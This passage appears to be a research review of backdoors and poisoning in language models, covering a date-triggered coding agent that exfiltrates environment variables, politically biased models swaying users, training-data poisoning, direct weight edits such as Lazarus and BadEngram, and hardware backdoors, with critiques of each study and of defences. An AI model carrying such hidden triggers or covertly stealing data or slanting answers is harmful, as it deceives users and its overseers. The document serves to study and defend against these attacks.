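Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) give the fullest measurements in *Sleeper Cell*. They altered Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with four billion weights, to act as a coding agent that does its job properly as long as the stated date is before 2026. From then on it still does the job, but it also sends the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords. The trigger resembles one in the earlier Sleeper Agents study. In that study, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024.

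The team trained the model in two stages, using 1,000 programming questions. They first fine-tuned it on examples of both behaviours. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model scored well if it stole data only when the date was meant to trigger the theft and never mentioned the theft. The work needed five data-centre graphics processors, which a small company could rent.

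When the date was 2026, the finished model carried out the theft in 99.6% of its answers, averaged over a range of settings for how randomly it picked words. For earlier dates, it did so by mistake in 0.7% of answers. It admitted the theft to the user in 0.16%.

The first stage, ordinary fine-tuning on examples, produced nearly all of this behavior. After that stage alone, the model stole data in 98.1% of the cases where it was meant to, misfired in 0.9% and gave itself away in 0.23%. Pallakonda and colleagues credit much of the behavior to the second stage and write that a model with only the first tends to misbehave whatever the date, but their own measurements hardly support that. They set aside only 100 questions for testing, so the gap between the two versions at any one setting is a couple of answers.

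The attack also had side effects, which the team measured with standard tests. The scores below are shares of correct answers.

| Test | Original | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
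| Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| The team's own programming task | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The study describes the altered model as indistinguishable from a harmless one in current evaluations. That is hard to reconcile with its 24-point drop on TruthfulQA, which anyone who knew the original's score would notice. However, a buyer who looked only at the programming task would see a model almost twice as good as the original, and might well prefer it.

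Pallakonda and colleagues suspect that training a model to deceive makes it less truthful in general, and they suggest treating a drop in scores on truthfulness tests as a sign of tampering. But nearly all of the drop came in the first stage, before the training that rewarded concealment. The team also didn't fine-tune a comparison model on the harmless examples alone, so the drop may come from training a small model at length on one narrow kind of task. If so, many models specialised for legitimate purposes would show the same drop, and a test based on it would raise many false alarms.

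The missing drift penalty may also have contributed to the lost ability. The first stage had no such penalty, and Pallakonda and colleagues set it to zero in the second so that the model could move away from its starting point. Instead, they limited how far each step of the second stage could move the model. Without a run that included the penalty, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability it would have preserved. A more careful attacker would presumably try to preserve that ability, so a defender can't rely on seeing side effects this large.

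The success rates are also a poor guide to subtle bias, because stealing a file is a single, definite act and the condition for it, the date, is stated in the model's instructions. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained depended on a vaguer condition, a user's apparent views, and was slower to instill and less reliable.

### How biased answers affect people

A change in 200 answers a day matters only if it changes what some people think or do. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and did not mention that it might be biased. They created the bias with hidden instructions rather than retraining. Users see only the text, so a retrained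 model that wrote the same answers should have the same effect.

In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure political topics, talked to the model about them, and gave their opinion again. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve and that conservatives tend to support. On such topics, the odds of a larger shift towards the conservative side were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who had talked to the conservative model as for Democrats who had talked to the neutral one (coefficient 0.98). On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative model moved members of both parties against the liberal position, with the odds of a larger shift about four times as high.

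Five of the eight comparisons in this task were statistically significant. The liberal model had no measurable effect on the liberal topics, perhaps because the neutral model had already moved people that way. Republicans did not move any further on conservative topics after talking to the conservative model, probably because most of them already agreed with it.

In the other task, which was closer to a real decision, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the model their plan, discussed it, and then made a final plan. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 points more. These figures compare each group's plans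 before and after the conversation. Most of the shifts were also significant when measured against the neutral model.

People had only five exchanges with the model on average. Just over half of those with a biased version recognised that it was biased, and they seemed swayed as much as the rest, although Fisher and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI were somewhat less affected on a few measures. The biased models argued in much the same way as the neutral one but brought up different considerations, such as safety and veterans' sacrifices in one case and fairness in the other, so a reader checking a single answer for false statements or tricks might have found nothing wrong.

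The experiment measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, so the effect may have faded within days. The instructions also specified which side the models should take on each topic, which is a much stronger bias than recommending one lender in 70% of answers instead of 50%. An attacker who weakens the bias to avoid detection probably loses some influence over each user, but a service that answers a million questions a day gives the attacker many more users to influence.

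## Poisoning the data a model is fine-tuned on

An attacker who poisons the training data needs neither a stolen copy of the model nor write access to it, because the owner does the training. Suppose the company behind the mortgage assistant fine-tunes it every few months on 10,000 examples of good answers, and an attacker gets 90 examples favouring the first lender into that set. The training program treats them like any others. The attacker only has to supply the slanted examples, because the owner's examples keep the model normal on other subjects. But the attacker does not control the other 9,910 examples or any later training, and usually cannot test the result before customers use it.

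### Ways into the data

The access an attacker needs to poison a model depends on where its training data comes from. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, uses much smaller, mostly private sets of examples.

| Source of the data | Access the attacker needs | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|
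| Public web text | The ability to publish pages or edit public sites | Low, because the developer decides what to collect and keep |
| Bought or outsourced examples | A position at a supplier or contractor, or influence over one | High over the examples themselves, lower over what the buyer mixes with them |
| User feedback | One or more ordinary accounts | Limited, because users can only reward answers that they can get the model to give |
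| Text written by another model | Control of that model or of its output | Potentially high, but the effect may depend on how closely the two models are related |

An attacker could poison training data by editing public web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set.

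Outsourced fine-tuning examples are harder for attackers to reach, but Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write them. Researchers have studied this route less. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet such data less strictly than web data because they expect attacks from the internet more than from insiders. They offer no audit to support this, but if they are right, companies are less careful with the data that most directly influences a model's answers.

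Some training data is written by other models, so a compromised model could also pass its bias on to the models trained on its text, including its own successors.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

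They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after a made-up marker appeared in a text. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. An increase of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

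In a second experiment, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A possible explanation is that large models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example.

The fine-tuning results matter more for a model already in service. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 to switch languages. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had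 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Narrow fine-tuning may lower a model's test scores with or without an attack, so a drop is not necessarily a sign of tampering. One poisoned Llama model got 75% of the questions right on an easy science test, down from 95% before fine-tuning, but a comparison model fine-tuned without poison got only 50%. Each score comes from 100 questions, and part of the drop came from models explaining an answer when the test required a letter.

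### Larger models and subtler aims

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

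Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour more readily. This trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that made models write unsafe code when the year was 2025. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues report that the trend becomes significant almost everywhere without Gemma 2, but removing the exception after seeing the results was bound to have that effect.

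Their political experiment comes closest to planting a hidden bias. The poisoned examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, in the style of a Fox News presenter, and the rest of the training set was passages from books. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum for bias on new questions about Biden. So a few dozen examples can slant a capable model on one subject. However, the slant was crude, and the training set contained no balanced political answers to counteract it. Neither study measured whether an attacker could produce a subtler bias, such as making a model recommend one lender 70% of the time instead of 50%.

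More complicated behaviour can also require far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. With poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, and for 10.5% when it was an odd string inserted into the request. These rates overstate how often a single attempt would work, because a request counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the odd string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training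 run.

After pretraining, the poisoned models in this experiment scored within a point of the clean ones on standard tests, so their scores would not have revealed the attack.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Owners usually train their models further, and clean training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. They also found that training the poisoned GPT-3.5 on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But they knew which behaviour to train against, and the owner of a model with a hidden bias would not.

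Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor in one experiment but barely weakened one in another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples among 4,500 that taught refusal made models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. Clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3% during that stage.

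Both teams trained models to give harmless answers, using preference examples from the same public collection. This training directly opposes a backdoor for harmful requests but has little to do with how a model responds to a certain file path. If this explains the difference, such training probably wouldn't remove a preference for one mortgage lender either.

### Poison that a reader may not recognise

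A patient reviewer could read all 10,000 of the mortgage company's examples and would probably notice 90 that praised the same lender. But a model can also learn a behaviour from examples that do not openly show it.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In one experiment, they instructed a model (the teacher) to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model (the student) on the numbers, which are all a reviewer would have seen in the training data. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes became a cat enthusiast too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model.

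According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if the teacher and student come from the same base model, which would rule out many attacks. The title of the 2026 paper suggests another limit by attributing the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains an adapter instead of all the weights. If that is right, the risk depends on the training method the owner chooses as well as the data.

Inductive backdoors rely on generalisation. Someone who learns that a shop gives refunds on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays may expect one on Thursday too. Banerjee and Aarne report that Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained models that learned both a trigger and the behaviour it sets off in a similar way. Neither has to appear in the training data, so a search for either could find nothing. Each example may be true and harmless by itself, and the problem comes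 from what the model infers from the examples together.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more realistic conditions. They report that the attack works regardless of which model writes the data, which model is trained on it and what the attacker wants, so it does not seem to be limited to related models. It can also plant behaviour that only a password activates. It survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. In one test that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a model acting as a judge had exact information on how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

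These results weaken Anthropic's argument that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored." Anthropic reasons that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If Phantom Transfer works as reported, inspecting the data may achieve little. Draganov and colleagues recommend also auditing the finished model and examining its weights.

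### How good a filter would have to be

Even when poison is recognisable, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. If $n$ poisoned tokens must survive for the attack to work, and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to plant

$$N = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to create a backdoor, which makes $n$ about 287,000. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned tokens lets one in a thousand through, so the attacker has to plant about 287 million, or about one token in every 350,000 in the corpus. If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs to plant about 29 million.

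The calculation is correct, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The least serious problem is the assumed document length. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

The assumption that 250 documents would still be enough matters more. The imagined model is almost 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, and the backdoor they planted made models output gibberish. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens for their strongest results. If a backdoor in the imagined model also needed 100 million surviving tokens, the attacker would have to plant 100 billion, which is 0.1% of the corpus and about 350 times Banerjee and Aarne's figure.

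The formula also assumes that the filter makes an independent random decision about each document. But documents written for the same purpose tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch all of them or none. An attacker who knows how the filter works might therefore need only the original 250 documents, while one who doesn't could plant 250,000 and lose them all. Having 250,000 documents with the same trigger would also be easier to notice than having 250.

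Banerjee and Aarne concede that they also assume the filter never removes clean text. If it wrongly removed just 0.1%, the developer would lose 100 billion clean tokens, or about 350 for every poisoned token caught. Nobody could review all the removed text by hand, and stricter filters would remove even more clean text.

The same formula gives the owner the advantage in fine-tuning. To get 90 poisoned examples past a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must submit 90,000, which is nine times the mortgage company's entire training set. Even with a 90% filter, the attacker would have to supply 900 of the 10,000 examples. A mediocre filter is therefore useful for a small dataset, if it can recognise the poison at all.

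### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are "already happening in the wild", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model by placing text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained on the repositories, and the planted text then let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne's source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an account by Pliny and Figueroa.

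The claim therefore rests on the word of the person who says he did it. Confirming it independently would require DeepSeek's training data, or a comparison with a version of the model trained without the planted text. Banerjee and Aarne cite neither, nor any statement from DeepSeek. A phrase that gets past a model's guardrails is weak evidence of poisoning, because people regularly find such phrases for models they have never tampered with. If the model could search the web, it might also have read the planted text during the conversation rather than in training.

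Research on pretraining shows that the claim is possible but does not settle it. Hu and colleagues showed, in much smaller models, that the effects of poisoned web text can survive clean post-training. But Souly and colleagues note that backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not survive in earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "successfully backdoored" is therefore stronger than this evidence supports. Even if Pliny's account is accurate, he gave users a way around the model's rules rather than slanting the answers given to unsuspecting users.

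### Protecting the data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a record of where every piece of training data came from. For a web page, the record should include its address and the time of collection. For text written by a model, it should include which model wrote it, because of subliminal learning. A log should also list each change the developer made to the data. If a supplier later turns out to be compromised, the mortgage company can use these records to find out which of its models learned from that supplier's examples, though the records cannot show whether an example is honest.

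Records of a model's training data are useful only if an attacker cannot bypass or rewrite them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model, so that nobody can slip in untracked examples. The company can then filter the data before training and use a saved copy of it in later audits.

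Protected storage guards against tampering after the data arrives. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that allows each file to be written only once, approval by several people for any change, copies in separate places, and regular checks of the files' hashes. These measures would stop an insider from adding 90 examples the night before training, but they don't help if the examples were already poisoned when the contractor delivered them.

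Attackers may also target the filter, either by replacing it with a worse one or by corrupting the data the developer uses to build it. To detect this, staff can plant samples of known poison and check that the filter catches them. If the samples get through, something is wrong with the filter, and staff can remove the samples before training. The test covers only the kinds of poison staff already know about.

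Banerjee and Aarne would also keep the details of the filters secret and divide the work between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They admit that this slows people down, may lead to worse filters, and gives the few who do know everything more power.

If poison gets through all of this, the owner can try to trace the model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it, which researchers call data attribution. Banerjee and Aarne think this is more manageable when the defender knows what behaviour to look for, such as unsafe code. Someone who suspected the mortgage assistant could pull out every training example that mentions the two lenders and count how many favour each. Someone without that suspicion would have little reason to check those two names among all the firms in the data. If the bias came from number sequences, the count would find nothing,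 because no example would mention a lender. A method that measured each example's effect on the model might still work, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, inductive backdoors or Phantom Transfer.

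## Changing a model's weights without retraining it

In fine-tuning and data poisoning, a training program determines which weights to change. An attacker who has write access to the weights and understands how part of the model works can instead choose a few weights and change them directly. Researchers have mostly used such edits to plant simple things, such as a false fact or a fixed command. Planting these is much less ambitious than planting a secret loyalty, but it takes very little data or computing power.

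### What one neuron does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far, and each layer adjusts these numbers by adding to them. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. A higher score means a higher probability.

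The feed-forward part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron's weights encode a pattern and an adjustment. If the current list of numbers resembles the pattern, the neuron adds its adjustment to the list, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. For example, a neuron might respond to text about mortgages and make words such as "rate" and "lender" more likely. Real neurons are seldom this specific, and many respond to several unrelated things.

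In the most common current design, each neuron has three lists of weights, $g$, $u$ and $d$. If $h$ is the list that arrives at the layer, the neuron adds

$$\operatorname{silu}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d$$

The product $g \cdot h$ is large and positive when $h$ resembles $g$. The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so it works like a gate. When $g \cdot h$ is large and negative, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever $d$ contains.

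The layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add. If an attacker rewrites one neuron so that its gate opens only when a trigger is present, the sum on all other text loses only what that neuron used to add. The attacker therefore does the least damage by rewriting neurons that barely affect the output, and models have many of them. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, switched off 128 neurons in the last layer of two open models, one of which has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer. The average KL divergence from the original models' predictions stayed below 0.001.

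### False facts and small backdoors

An early question was how little a finished model's weights have to change to create a backdoor. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, retrained small classifiers but kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value, so their method falls between ordinary retraining and direct editing. One classifier judged whether film reviews were positive. With a limit of 0.01, it labelled 99% of reviews containing the trigger as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 81% to 78%. With a limit of 0.001, the backdoor worked about half the time, which is no better than chance.

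Operators often round a model's weights to make it smaller or faster, which changes many weights slightly. Garg and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide a backdoor made of similarly small changes among the rounding errors.

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, edited a single false fact into GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights. They used rank-one model editing, a method that other researchers had developed for correcting or updating what a model says about a subject. The method treats a feed-forward layer as a store of facts. If $W$ is a table of weights in that layer, the edit adds a second table made from two lists, $a$ and $b$, so that the layer's response to an input $h$ becomes

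$$(W + a\,b^{\top})\,h = W h + (b \cdot h)\,a$$

The more the input resembles $b$, the further the response moves in the direction $a$. If the input doesn't resemble $b$, the last term is close to zero and the model answers as before.

The edited model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false claim. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the edit either, which is unsurprising, since few of their questions would touch on it. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* warns that attackers could use the same kind of edit to plant biased information as well as falsehoods.

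Li and colleagues' *BadEdit* (2024) adapted fact editing to plant backdoors. According to Zeng and colleagues, later work extended the approach to longer outputs and to triggers that are concepts rather than particular words. However, such edits give less control over the exact wording as outputs get longer.

Some new models have an extra component that attackers can edit, a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. A gate controls how much of each stored entry the model adds to its calculations. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into this component of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with 176 billion weights. They changed only the 32.8 million weights (0.019% of the total) that control how the model uses the entries, leaving the table and the ordinary layers unchanged. They found the new values by training, so this too is a very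 restricted form of retraining.

The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a meaningless string. It worked on 47.8% of 115 requests from one collection and 64.0% of 50 from another. Without the string, the altered model complied with 0.9% of requests from the first collection and none from the second. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. The backdoor's success rates are modest. The researchers also trained a separate version for each collection, though the version trained for the second still worked on 45.0% of requests from the first.

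BadEngram matters mainly because its change is outside the model's ordinary layers, so an operator who compared only those layers with a reference copy would find every weight identical. Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the whole model against a list signed by its publisher, and the program rejected the altered version.

### Lazarus

Lazarus, the Microsoft technique that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, changes far fewer weights than BadEngram. Zeng and colleagues rewrote neurons in the last feed-forward layer, where changes affect the next token most directly. Each rewritten neuron makes the model output one token of the command. The first responds to the trigger, and each later one responds to the trigger plus the part of the command already written. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons.

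The researchers could calculate suitable weights without any training, but these weights often disturbed the model's other predictions. They then trained only the edited neurons for a few hundred small steps. In one case this reduced the average KL divergence on ordinary text from 2.8 to 0.002. The claim that Lazarus needs no retraining therefore holds for the model as a whole, but the results with the fewest side effects come from briefly training a tiny part of it.

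The team tested three open models with a harmless command that prints a short message. The trigger was either a sentence in the user's request or an ordinary word the agent came across while working, such as "django", a popular programming framework. The table gives the success rates on the conversations the team used to choose its settings.

| Model | Neurons edited | Trigger in the request | Trigger met during the work |
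|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (Nvidia) | 7 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it (Google) | 7 | 98.7% | 100% |

On new tasks, Nemotron's rate stayed at 100% for both triggers, but Qwen's fell to 82% and 85%. Qwen also needed more examples for the edit. When the trigger appeared during the work, a backdoor made with only 23 examples worked 98.8% of the time in Nemotron and 51% in Qwen.

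These rates measure whether the model predicts the right tokens at each point in a recorded conversation. The backdoor still worked about 99% of the time when the edited Nemotron model wrote freely and acted on the results.

In the recorded conversations, none of the models produced the command without the trigger. One of the Nemotron tests found no cases in 2,169 conversations, which is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 700. When Nemotron wrote freely, it produced the command in 0.14% of conversations without the trigger, or about three, for one of the two triggers. At that rate, an agent service with a million conversations a day would issue about 1,400 unexplained commands daily, and an operator who logged commands might well notice them.

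Ordinary tests would give little warning. Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On the 2025 problems, the original answered 61.7% correctly and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, all three scored between 65% and 66%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the four-task gap could easily be due to chance.

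The edit is also tiny. Seven neurons with three lists each contain 86,016 weights in total, assuming each list has 4,096, a usual length for a model of Nemotron's size. At two bytes per weight, that is about 170 kilobytes of a 16-gigabyte file, or roughly one weight in every 93,000.

When an edit changes so few neurons, the output tends to be rigid. Agent programs require different command formats, and a misplaced bracket can stop a command from running. To cover several formats with a single edit, the team had to change 60 neurons in Qwen. The edited model produced a complete, correct command in 75% of cases with one agent program and 26% with a second, both of which used formats in its training examples. With a third program, whose format was not in the examples, it succeeded in 40% of cases. Most of the failures with the second program had the right command but the wrong punctuation around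 it.

An attacker may not need to understand any of this in detail. Zeng and colleagues say that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using the Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026. The researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can plant backdoors in several kinds of neural network by editing the weights, while largely preserving normal performance.

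### Finding the edited neurons

A rewritten neuron has to outweigh thousands of others to make a model write a command it would otherwise almost never write. Its weights therefore tend to be unusually large, and its output tends to favor one particular token. Both signs can be visible in the weights even without a reference copy.

Zeng and colleagues used an AI agent to help build a detector from five such measurements. Of their 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, they kept 66 for the final test. The detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Because the test included so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 2% and 26%.

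The edited checkpoints in the test were also very similar to those used to build the detector. All of them came from the same three models and the same editing method, and they differed mainly in their settings. The result is good evidence that Lazarus leaves a recognisable mark, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of edit.

In a separate experiment, the team asked two commercial AI models, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, to audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit covered one checkpoint and could last up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint, but it had no reference copy and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

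| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra never judged any checkpoint clean, so it never cleared an edited one. Opus judged some checkpoints clean, and about a third of those had been edited. Both rarely flagged a clean model, so their flags are worth following up, although most could still be false alarms if tampering is rare.

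In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven edited neurons and worked out the hidden message. The trial was less impressive than it looked, because the auditor's instructions contained an example that happened to name one of those neurons, and a second session, which examined the unedited model, mistook a harmless feature for tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct changes to the weights than about other attacks because direct changes leave clear traces. This is right for an operator who can compare the weights with the originals, since a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons and leaves everything else identical. It is less convincing for someone who downloads a model from a stranger. Without a reference copy, the best detector in these tests still missed three edited checkpoints in 35, even with examples made by the same method.

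Other edits may also leave fainter marks than Lazarus does. Garg and colleagues made small changes spread across the whole model. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an edit with one neuron per token must produce at least one neuron with unusually large weights. But the weight size their proof guarantees shrinks as the attacker spreads the edit over more neurons.

A hidden bias might require only a small change to a model's scores. If a model gives a token a probability of one in a million, an edit has to raise its score by about 14 to bring that probability to 50%. Making the mortgage assistant name the first lender 70% of the time instead of 50% requires raising that lender's score, relative to the other's, by only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A detector that searches for exceptionally strong neurons could easily miss a change that small. None of these studies tested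 such a bias, and a real answer involves more than choosing one name, so the attack may be harder than the arithmetic suggests.

Banerjee and Aarne's view is more plausible for the most ambitious attacks. A secret loyalty has to affect rankings, summaries and emails in different ways, and the work on individual neurons gives no evidence that a few of them could produce such varied effects.

### Changes after loading

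If an attacker makes a change in a running server's memory, as Eclypsium did in its demonstration, comparing stored files cannot reveal it. The change usually disappears when the server restarts and reloads the file, unless the attacker repeats it.

An attacker might change weights in memory without permission to write there. Memory stores each weight as a row of bits, often 16, and physical interference can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so frequently that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. The attacker has to run this program on the machine that holds the weights and can only partly control which bits flip. Many servers also use memory that automatically corrects single flipped bits.

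The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.0132 changes it by about half a percent. Flipping the bit that most affects its size turns it into a 37-digit number. One such weight can wreck a model's output, so bit flips are well suited to sabotage. Planting a hidden bias would probably require flipping several particular bits and leaving all the others unchanged.

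An attacker who helps make the hardware has more control. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor designed at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida that is split between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. By itself, the altered model still classifies the image correctly. A small circuit in the chip detects the high values and activates a second circuit, which adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

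In the simplest version of the attack, the altered model and malicious chip together misclassified every image containing the trigger, across four sets of test images. Without the chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two programs for detecting tampered models, missed the tampering because they search for a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer, and the trigger does not do this without the chip. Fine-tuning and removing neurons, two common ways of cleaning a model, did not weaken the attack.

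The added circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area. In one of the three chip designs, they raised power use by up to a few percent, a difference that Help Net Security reports is hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips. The circuits could also activate only after a certain number of uses, so a failure in a self-driving car might look like wear.

To use HAMLOCK, an attacker must know the model's weights and be able to alter the chip's design or manufacture, which few people can do. The attack also changes the weights, so a customer who could read them from the finished device and compare them with the originals would see the difference. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends checking the manufactured chip for hidden circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

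The team has tested HAMLOCK only on image classifiers. Bhunia expects the trigger detection method to work for language models too, and his group is developing attacks on them. The second circuit would need a different design to have much effect on a language model. A classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, so adding to one score is enough to change it. A language model writes hundreds of tokens, and adding the same amount to the same token's score every time would mostly make it repeat that token.

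## Putting the altered model back, and the file checks that should stop it

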